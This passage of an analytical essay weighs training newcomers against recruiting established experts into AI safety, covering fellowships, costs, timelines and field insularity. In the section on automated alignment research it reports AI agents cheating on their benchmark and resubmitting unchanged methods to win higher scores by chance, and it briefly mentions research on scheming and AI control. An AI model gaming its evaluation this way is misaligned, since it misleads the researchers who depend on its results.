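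Taken at face value, these figures are a weak reason for an expert to stay in her field. If moving cuts her chance of an important result from 7.4% to 2.2%, she still does more good by moving as long as an important result in the new subject is worth at least 3.4 times one in the old. People who put existential risk first think the ratio is far higher. The figures are more useful for deciding whom to approach, because experts lose more of that chance the further they move from their old subject. Bengio's move from building neural networks to trying to make them safe was a short one.

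Hill and colleagues also compared experts who moved with experts who stayed. An employer in AI safety has to choose between an expert who moved and a 24-year-old with no earlier work to move away from, and the pivot penalty doesn't show which of them to hire.

Changing subject puts even beginners at a disadvantage. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large public university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study something other than the subject of their last degree. The researchers found that, among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, an average-sized change lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have the same effect.

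Students who had changed subject also took longer to graduate. At any given time, they were about 11% less likely to finish than students who hadn't. But they published about as much and received about as many citations. They were no more likely to produce exceptional work, so these results don't support the hope that outsiders fail more often but sometimes succeed spectacularly. Admissions committees had selected all these students and may have demanded more of those from other subjects, so an average applicant from outside might have done worse.

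Xiang and colleagues found that the admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller among applicants with a recommendation from someone who had published in the new subject. By the team's main measure of distance, this difference could have been chance, but by two others it was statistically significant. It would make sense for a familiar referee to help an applicant who is new to the subject.

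### Paying scientists to move

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's medical research, sometimes announce grants for a particular topic. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers used NIH data from 2002 to 2009 and measured how close each topic was to a scientist's work by checking how much of the announcement's wording had already appeared in the scientist's published abstracts. Scientists were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to their own work.

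Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that even a small change of topic requires substantial funding. According to an earlier version of his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers called a change of that size a "qualitatively small difference". At that rate, the $5 million that Yudkowsky mentioned would pay for five years of a fairly minor change by one scientist.

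This price is probably an overestimate for existential risk. Myers studied scientists who mostly had no reason to prefer the new topic except the grant, and who had to write an application that might fail. Someone who already thinks AI could kill her children may need only enough to pay the rent while she learns. The published version also reports that more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the additional cost.

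In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) was surprised that virtually no money from any major funding agency explicitly pays for scientists to change their research focus. Funders expect papers, and he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists redirect their laboratories. A professor who needs a year of reading before she can contribute to a new subject therefore has to fund that year some other way.

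### Moving into a young field

Most of the papers and grants in these studies come from sciences with long literatures. A chemist who moves into immunology competes with people who have been reading about it for thirty years. In AI safety, few people have even five years' experience, so the same chemist would have much less to catch up on. Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. Both facts suggest that the penalty for changing fields is smaller in AI safety than in medicine.

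Other features of a young field could make the pivot penalty larger. Following Yudkowsky's point about feedback, an expert can keep habits that worked in her old subject for years if nothing shows her that they are failing. Her reputation may not help much, because AI safety employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they know. Nobody has measured the penalty for AI safety, and citations would be a poor measure, since a much-cited paper may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

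### How a research fellowship works

A fellowship is fairly close to the grant that Myers couldn't find, because it pays people while they learn a field, though they are also expected to produce something. MATS, the best-known fellowship in AI safety, has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. According to MATS (2026), summer fellows spend twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or at home, working on a project they usually plan with a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit. A research manager checks in with them and helps when a project gets stuck. Fellows write a research plan and later present a poster at a symposium. About three-quarters then continue for another 6 to 12 months on full funding, so most of the time people spend at MATS comes after the advertised programme.

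Competition for places at MATS has become much stiffer. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported 429 applicants and an acceptance rate of 15%. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports that 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) got offers. A language model screened out the weakest applicants and graded the rest. About 800 then applied to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them.

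The grading for experimental research had its own pivot penalty. Applicants kept all their marks for research skill if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, 85% if it was in a neighbouring area and 60% if it was distant. Research skill made up half of the total score, so an outstanding researcher from a distant subject could lose a fifth of the available marks before any mentor considered her.

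Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a newer programme with a narrower purpose. Its mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities. Fellows choose among them and work full-time for four months. Anthropic doesn't ask for a doctorate or earlier work in machine learning, and has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. It doesn't state an acceptance rate in its latest call for applicants.

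| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows so far | Over 500 since late 2021 | Over 200 since early 2025 |
| Length | 10 weeks (autumn 2026), often followed by 6–12 months more | 4 months |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month | $3,850 a week |
| Computing budget | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Work afterwards | About 80% of those from before 2025 work on AI safety | Over 35% joined Anthropic to work on AI safety |
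| Other results | About 10% founded an AI safety organisation or team | Over 65% published work from the fellowship |

The terms for MATS come from its announcement of the autumn programme, which also said that MATS was moving to three cohorts a year. The stipend figure for Anthropic's fellows comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago page for its graduate students. The two figures for work afterwards are not comparable, because MATS counts everyone working in the field, while Anthropic's 35% leaves out fellows who went on to do safety work elsewhere. Anthropic says there are many of them. Other fellowships probably place a smaller share of their fellows than MATS does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* treats 80% as a likely ceiling for the field as a whole, and expects lower shares from short or remote programmes.

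### Who would have come anyway

The 80% figure doesn't show how well the training works because, as with MIRI's hires from its summer programme, many of these people might have entered the field anyway.

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would most likely have been doing without the program. About 24% said alignment research alone, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said other work at a technology company. In an earlier survey, 35% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that willing to work unpaid would probably have entered the field anyway.

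Alumni also give some of the credit to things other than what they learned. When MATS surveyed them in 2025 about how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference can help the person who gets it a lot without making them a better researcher. It may still help the field, since employers spend less time looking and make fewer bad hires.

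Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, looked for better evidence in the published material of 17 programmes, including both of these. She is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. None of the programmes had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. She pointed out that every programme already had what it needed to make this comparison, because each scores its applicants, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details.

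She proposes comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The last applicant accepted and the first rejected are nearly the same apart from the fellowship, whereas the best and worst applicants probably differ in many other ways. If many more of those just above the cut-off are working on AI safety eighteen months later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Most of the outcomes are on LinkedIn, so nobody would have to fill in another survey.

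MATS's data suggest that scores near the admission cutoff would be close to random. MATS compared what it knew about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test helped people get in but had almost no relation to how well they did afterwards. That relation is weak partly because MATS has ratings only for people it accepted, most of whom had good scores. If it had also admitted people who couldn't program, the test would have looked much more useful.

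Rejected applicants also try again, which complicates the comparison. In *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers*, MATS found that 26% of the people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before, and that they made up nearly half of those whom mentors ranked. Suppose that 80% of people just above the line end up in the field, against 62% of those just below it. The gap is 18 points. But if 40% of the lower group later got into a fellowship, the two groups differed by only 60 points in whether they had attended one. The effect of attending is then

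18 / 0.6 = 30 points,

assuming that everyone above the line took up the offer and that an offer made no difference to anyone who would have attended a fellowship either way. A single cohort is too small for this, so several programmes would have to combine their records.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety faster, even if they would have arrived eventually. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery, partly because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick the people they work with, and partly because he thinks AGI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that her design would use old applications and would not change how mentors choose. It could also measure speed by comparing how long each group took to find a first job.

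Someone who has run AI safety courses had a different worry, that a comparison at the cut-off would miss the best participants. His programme admits about fifteen people at a time but exists mainly for the best three, who he thinks may achieve more than the other twelve together. Thomas-Walters thought the best people were also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. If he is right, one fellow could justify a whole cohort.

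Even a perfect comparison of applicants would leave out the people they compete with for jobs. If a MATS fellow gets a post that an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken, the fellowship has changed who works there but not how many people do. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

### What each additional person costs

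Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. If a share *a* of fellows work in the field afterwards, and a share *b* would have done so anyway, the cost of each additional person is

$40,800 / (a − b).

With *a* at 80%, everything depends on *b*, which nobody knows.

| Share who would have entered anyway | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|
| 0% | $51,000 |
| 40% | $102,000 |
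| 50% | $136,000 |
| 60% | $204,000 |
| 70% | $408,000 |

The true costs are probably higher, because mentors work without pay. In the winter of 2023–24, 95% of them said that another fellow would take time away from their own projects. On the other hand, if every fellow who stays in the field would otherwise have joined a year later, MATS is buying an extra year of a researcher's work for $51,000, which is less than a year's salary for most of these researchers. So Kidd's emphasis on speed is reasonable if fellows do arrive that much sooner.

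Anthropic's programme costs more per fellow. Each receives about $65,000 in stipend over four months and uses about $60,000 of computing, for a total of $125,000 before benefits, offices and mentors' time. Since 35% of fellows joined the company, that is around $360,000 per hire. This figure overstates the cost of hiring because it leaves out the value of fellows who went elsewhere and of research that Anthropic wanted done in any case.

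An outside group, Arb Research, tried to estimate *b* for AI Safety Camp, an older and much cheaper programme. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, the group traced the careers of 101 participants before and after the camp and judged which of them would have succeeded without it. It concluded that the camp turns 5–10% of its participants into new AI safety researchers. Unlike the 80% figure, this counts only people who wouldn't have become researchers otherwise. If the camp had 100 participants in a year and spent between $60,000 and $300,000, the range it has proposed, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. The judgements about who would have succeeded anyway are subjective, and a new researcher from the camp may be less experienced than one from MATS.

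Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for persuading an established expert to move into the field, and the expert may bear much of the cost. A software engineer on $300,000 a year who takes unpaid leave for a twelve-week fellowship with a $15,000 stipend loses about $54,000. If she stays in the field afterward, she may lose more than that every year.

### Which route suits which job

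Experts have the clearest advantage in skills that other industries have taught for decades. AI companies have to build safety methods into working products without making them worse at anything else, and MATS Research found that this takes senior engineering skills, which people usually gain over years in industry. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff, so a newcomer who has completed a fellowship has little chance of getting one. Experts have a similar advantage in information security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that nearly half of the AI companies' posts on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for it, and that very few programmes teach it to people entering the field.

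In policy, knowledge of how government works is scarce, including which agency can act, when a bill has a chance, and how to get along with people on the other side. The people MATS Research interviewed thought nobody could learn this from reading alone. A former congressional aide already knows it, and could probably learn enough about AI more easily than a machine-learning graduate could learn how Congress works. A young person can still learn it by working in a legislator's office, which the interviewees recommended over writing policy papers in isolation.

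The choice is harder in research that has no agreed method. Employers there most want research taste, the ability to pick a promising question, cut it down to a manageable size and drop it if it isn't working. Fellowships seem to teach this less well than they teach facts. After a few months, the winter 2023–24 fellows estimated that they had improved by 1.9 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge, but by only 1.35 in research taste. Some employers told MATS Research that three months is too short even to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

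An established scientist has taste in her own subject. Hill's results suggest that she loses some of it, or at least some of its benefit, when she moves to a distant field. How much she would keep in AI safety probably depends on the question she works on. A neuroscientist who has spent her career working out what cells do from recordings may find the inside of a neural network fairly familiar, but her training helps her less in deciding which future dangers deserve attention.

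Demand is moving towards people with this kind of judgement. The organisations in the MATS interviews expected to need fewer junior people to run experiments within two to five years, because AI will do more of that work. They had also noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they can tell when code is badly designed. A fellowship that teaches newcomers to run other people's experiments quickly may therefore be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarcer, unless it can also teach them to choose which experiments to run.

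The fellowships provide little evidence of how well experts would do, because few have taken part. Only 10% of MATS's winter 2023–24 fellows had finished a doctorate, and nearly half were still students. Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. A professor who has supervised twenty doctoral students already has experience in mentoring, which is what the field lacks most, but she would first have to spend some time as a beginner, possibly under a much younger mentor.

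## Time, growth and side effects

Training takes time, so the choice between training and recruiting depends partly on how long people have before the danger arrives. Suppose a trainee needs two years to learn the work and then produces one unit of it a year. A recruited expert is ready after six months, but because she has left her own subject she produces only 0.6 units a year. After T years (once T is past 2), the trainee has produced T − 2 units and the expert 0.6(T − 0.5). The trainee catches up when

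T − 2 = 0.6(T − 0.5),

which gives T = 4.25 years.

| Years from the start | Trainee's total | Expert's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 24 | 22 | 14.1 |

The figures are invented, and small changes to them matter a lot. If the expert produces 0.9 units a year, the trainee needs 15.5 years to catch up. If instead the trainee can learn the work in one year, which is closer to the length of a long fellowship, she catches up after 1.75 years.

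The trainee can be the better choice even if a donor thinks T is probably short. Suppose there is a 70% chance that only two years are left and a 30% chance that ten are. The trainee's expected total is 2.4 units and the expert's is 2.34, because the trainee gets much more done than the expert if there are ten years. This assumes that a unit of work is worth the same in both cases. It may be worth more if time is short, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and that would favour the expert.

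General training for people already in the field involves hardly any delay. A workshop that made 1,100 people 2% more productive would add the equivalent of 22 workers, but evidence is still needed that a workshop can do this.

### Adults before children

In 2016 a commenter called Squark suspected that CFAR assumed most of the important events would happen within one or two decades. Squark thought CFAR should otherwise put more effort into teaching children. Salamon replied that she didn't assume this, and that the next decade or two might be pivotal but the rest of the century also mattered a good deal.

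She had other reasons for starting with adults. If MIRI hired a thoughtful adult straight away, that person would improve the small field's culture and its later research. Adults with experience in business or science could also tell CFAR quickly whether a class seemed useful, whereas teenagers were more likely to be enthusiastic about everything. Adults could often pay, too. She agreed that teaching children might achieve more per person, and wanted to expand SPARC, a summer programme for younger students.

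Salamon's first reason favours adults even if there is plenty of time, because early work makes later work better. The example above ignores this, so it is somewhat unfair to the expert. But the case for teaching children has changed since she wrote her answer in 2016. Someone who was fourteen then is now 24 or 25, about the age of many research fellows, so teaching children at that time could have been worthwhile. A fourteen-year-old who starts now will not reach that age until 2036 or 2037.

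### How much time is left

Forecasters disagree about whether 2036 is too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

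The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

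The two groups used different definitions, but beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as hard as beating good professionals in office jobs, so definitions can't explain the gap. Timing explains some of it, because the AI Futures Project relied heavily on a later estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4% even in the project's most aggressive model.

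That is evidence the panel didn't have, but it is shaky. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also move a lot from one quarter to the next. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. The large revision came in November. A two-year training programme will probably outlast several such revisions.

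The panel also has reason to doubt its own dates. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would reliably complete by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, but a model passed three hours before the survey closed. That fits Todd's finding that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

Suppose a trainee and an expert both start at the end of 2026. If human researchers stop mattering at the end of 2027, the trainee will have produced nothing and the expert 0.3 units. If human researchers matter until the end of 2050, the trainee will have produced 22 units and the expert 14.1. On the shorter forecast, neither contributes much, and nearly all progress depends on people already working in the field.

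The value of training newcomers also depends on whether anyone can gain more time. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. That would take people who already know how to draft laws or negotiate with China, and few of them could be trained from scratch by next summer. If they succeeded, the extra time would make training newcomers worthwhile again.

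### What AI leaves for people to do

A skill can lose its value well before AI becomes dangerous if AI can do the same work better or more cheaply. This has begun in one part of AI safety.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and trying training methods, and sharing the results. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

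The researchers also gave 28 people up to eight hours each to suggest ideas for seven of the faults. The participants had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, so they were roughly at the stage when the trainee in the example becomes productive. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents would have cost about $130 over that time, plus computing. The researchers paid the human participants $150 an hour.

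The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test an idea and improve it, while people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of around 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The scoring was hard on first attempts, because a method received no credit unless it improved every test. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero.

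An employer has to compare hiring another junior researcher with running more agents, and in that comparison the agents' ability to make 150 attempts is a real advantage. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them. People still had to choose the faults, build or select the tests, and watch for cheating, which a monitor found in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

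AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do as well about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so it may have had little judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

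*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature up to 2025, which the researchers compared with human papers published in the same fields in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, so the models were probably not finding good ideas that people had missed.

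This fits employers' growing demand for judgement and supports Salamon's emphasis on epistemic rationality. It also changes the break-even point. If AI makes the trainee and the expert each five times as productive, the trainee still catches up after 4.25 years. If AI helps the expert more, because she can tell which of 150 results to believe, she might produce 0.8 units for each unit the trainee produces, and the trainee would need eight years to catch up.

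### A field that nearly tripled

The estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety in 2025 consists of about 620 in technical research and 490 in policy, advocacy and similar work. Its author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. He used an AI search tool to help list every organisation he could find, then looked at their websites to estimate how many staff worked on safety.

Some of the apparent growth may come from a more complete list. The total is also rough. It leaves out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, but it counts one organisation twice and includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where one staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Topaz and colleagues gave much higher figures in April 2026, though they may have used a looser definition.

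Like the growth since 2008, these rough counts can be used to test Salamon's upper bound. If a tenth of the field was above her threshold in both years, that group grew from 40 people in 2022 to 110 in 2025. If the additional 70 already had the necessary qualities in 2022, the unprompted share p was at most 40 / 110, or 36%, that year.

Salamon could avoid this conclusion by saying that almost none of the newcomers are above the threshold. The growth figures can't refute her, because they mostly show that there were more jobs. About 440 of the 1,100 people worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including some 125 at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. A government can usually fill the posts it creates, whether or not any of the people it hires would have noticed the danger unaided.

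She could also say that the evidence changed. Before ChatGPT, a sensible person might have decided to wait until there were systems worth studying. That is a fair defence of the people who waited, but it undermines the bound. If people above the threshold could reasonably stay away in 2022, their absence did not show that they lacked rationality, competence or caring, and other people's absence now may not show it either.

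### Awareness ahead of insight

Salamon also warned in her 2016 post that recruiting could do harm if political skill, public awareness and good intentions grew faster than insight into AI risk and good habits of thought about it.

Suppose a field has 100 people, 20 of whom have excellent judgement, and it recruits 200 more, ten of whom do. The field now has 30 people with excellent judgement, but their share has fallen from 20% to 10%, so a newcomer is half as likely to work alongside one. The field is better off if its members work on separate projects, but it may be worse off if they have to agree on one policy and everyone has an equal say.

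Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, thinks safety researchers have already done a great deal to advance the technology they feared. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) focuses on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, partly as a step towards supervising much more capable systems, but it also made language models far more pleasant to use. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size.

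Ngo gives other examples. Some safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, which could look things up online, because they hoped this would make models more honest. A researcher on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and persuaded it to take large language models seriously.

Many of these people argued that it could be safer to make some progress early, because if computing power builds up while nobody uses it well, someone may later make a sudden and dangerous leap. Ngo points out that people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public understanding. Once they had a reason to speed up all three, there was little left that could slow progress later.

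The researchers Ngo criticises have defended their work. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if its makers had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Others said that if they didn't build something, somebody else would. Ngo replies that the person most likely to build it instead was often another safety-minded researcher at a rival company, who was making the same argument.

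The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team gave the fullest reply. He agreed that he would probably have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. The most visible faults in AI products are often alignment faults, so fixing them also makes the products more valuable. Today's models could cause a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in ordinary language that people can monitor. He thinks safety research may be partly responsible for this, while Ngo thinks it is mostly luck.

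Ngo is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended shouldn't be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to be confident that faster progress was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. His evidence shows that safety researchers contributed to faster progress, but it is much weaker evidence that this made the world more dangerous.

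It is also hard to blame on careless recruiting, because Christiano and the others were among the most capable people in the field. Ngo thinks safety researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of similar size. If he is right about them, they lacked the ability to notice when an argument was convenient for them. Salamon would call that a failure of epistemic rationality. She describes how CFAR came to favour whatever persuaded its guests, which suggests that people who teach this skill can fail in the same way.

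The field's rewards make the problem worse. A member of a research group in Prague recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed several fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable. It published none of them and moved on to other work. It got almost no credit for this, and struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding has improved in 2026. Recruiters who look for impressive achievements will find people who published such ideas and overlook those who chose not to.

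### Recruiting the like-minded

Newcomers may also copy the people they admire without understanding their reasons. Another commenter under Ngo's essay cited AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that wants to cause it. Redwood Research had particular reasons for working on it, but the commenter thought the many junior researchers who followed had largely wasted their time. He suggested they might have done better to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts before running any experiments. A third commenter doubted that the average MATS fellow still knows the main arguments about existential risk well. These are only impressions, but six weeks of reading would be a quick remedy.

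A field is more likely to make this kind of mistake if its members know one another too well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who share funders, offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few cities. (Coefficient Giving, the largest of those funders, also funds Transformer.) Language researchers outside the field complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, keep rediscovering existing methods. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, note that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers. They compare this research with work on ape language fifty years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what they saw.

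People already in the field have a reasonable defence for favouring people they know and not waiting for peer review. When Alex Altair was choosing members for a new research team, he found it much easier to take someone he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years elsewhere. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, researchers who wait for reviewers could miss the whole period in which their work matters.

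Speed helps a field produce more, but it doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. Suppose n people each estimate something, and their errors have a correlation of r with one another. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are independent. With r at 0.1, a hundred people are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten. So a field that grows tenfold by hiring people who think as it does will get through far more experiments, but its collective opinion on whether those experiments matter will hardly improve. Halving the correlation would do more for that opinion than recruiting another ten thousand people of the same kind.

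Training can narrow a field in the same way. When a commenter asked why CFAR didn't teach future politicians, Salamon said she would welcome them, but that CFAR could more easily reach and help students with a strong background in science and mathematics. She credited Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and a few others with improving her own thinking. If a school picks the students it finds easiest to teach, and its teachers learned from the same few people, its graduates may think more clearly but still make the same mistakes as one another.
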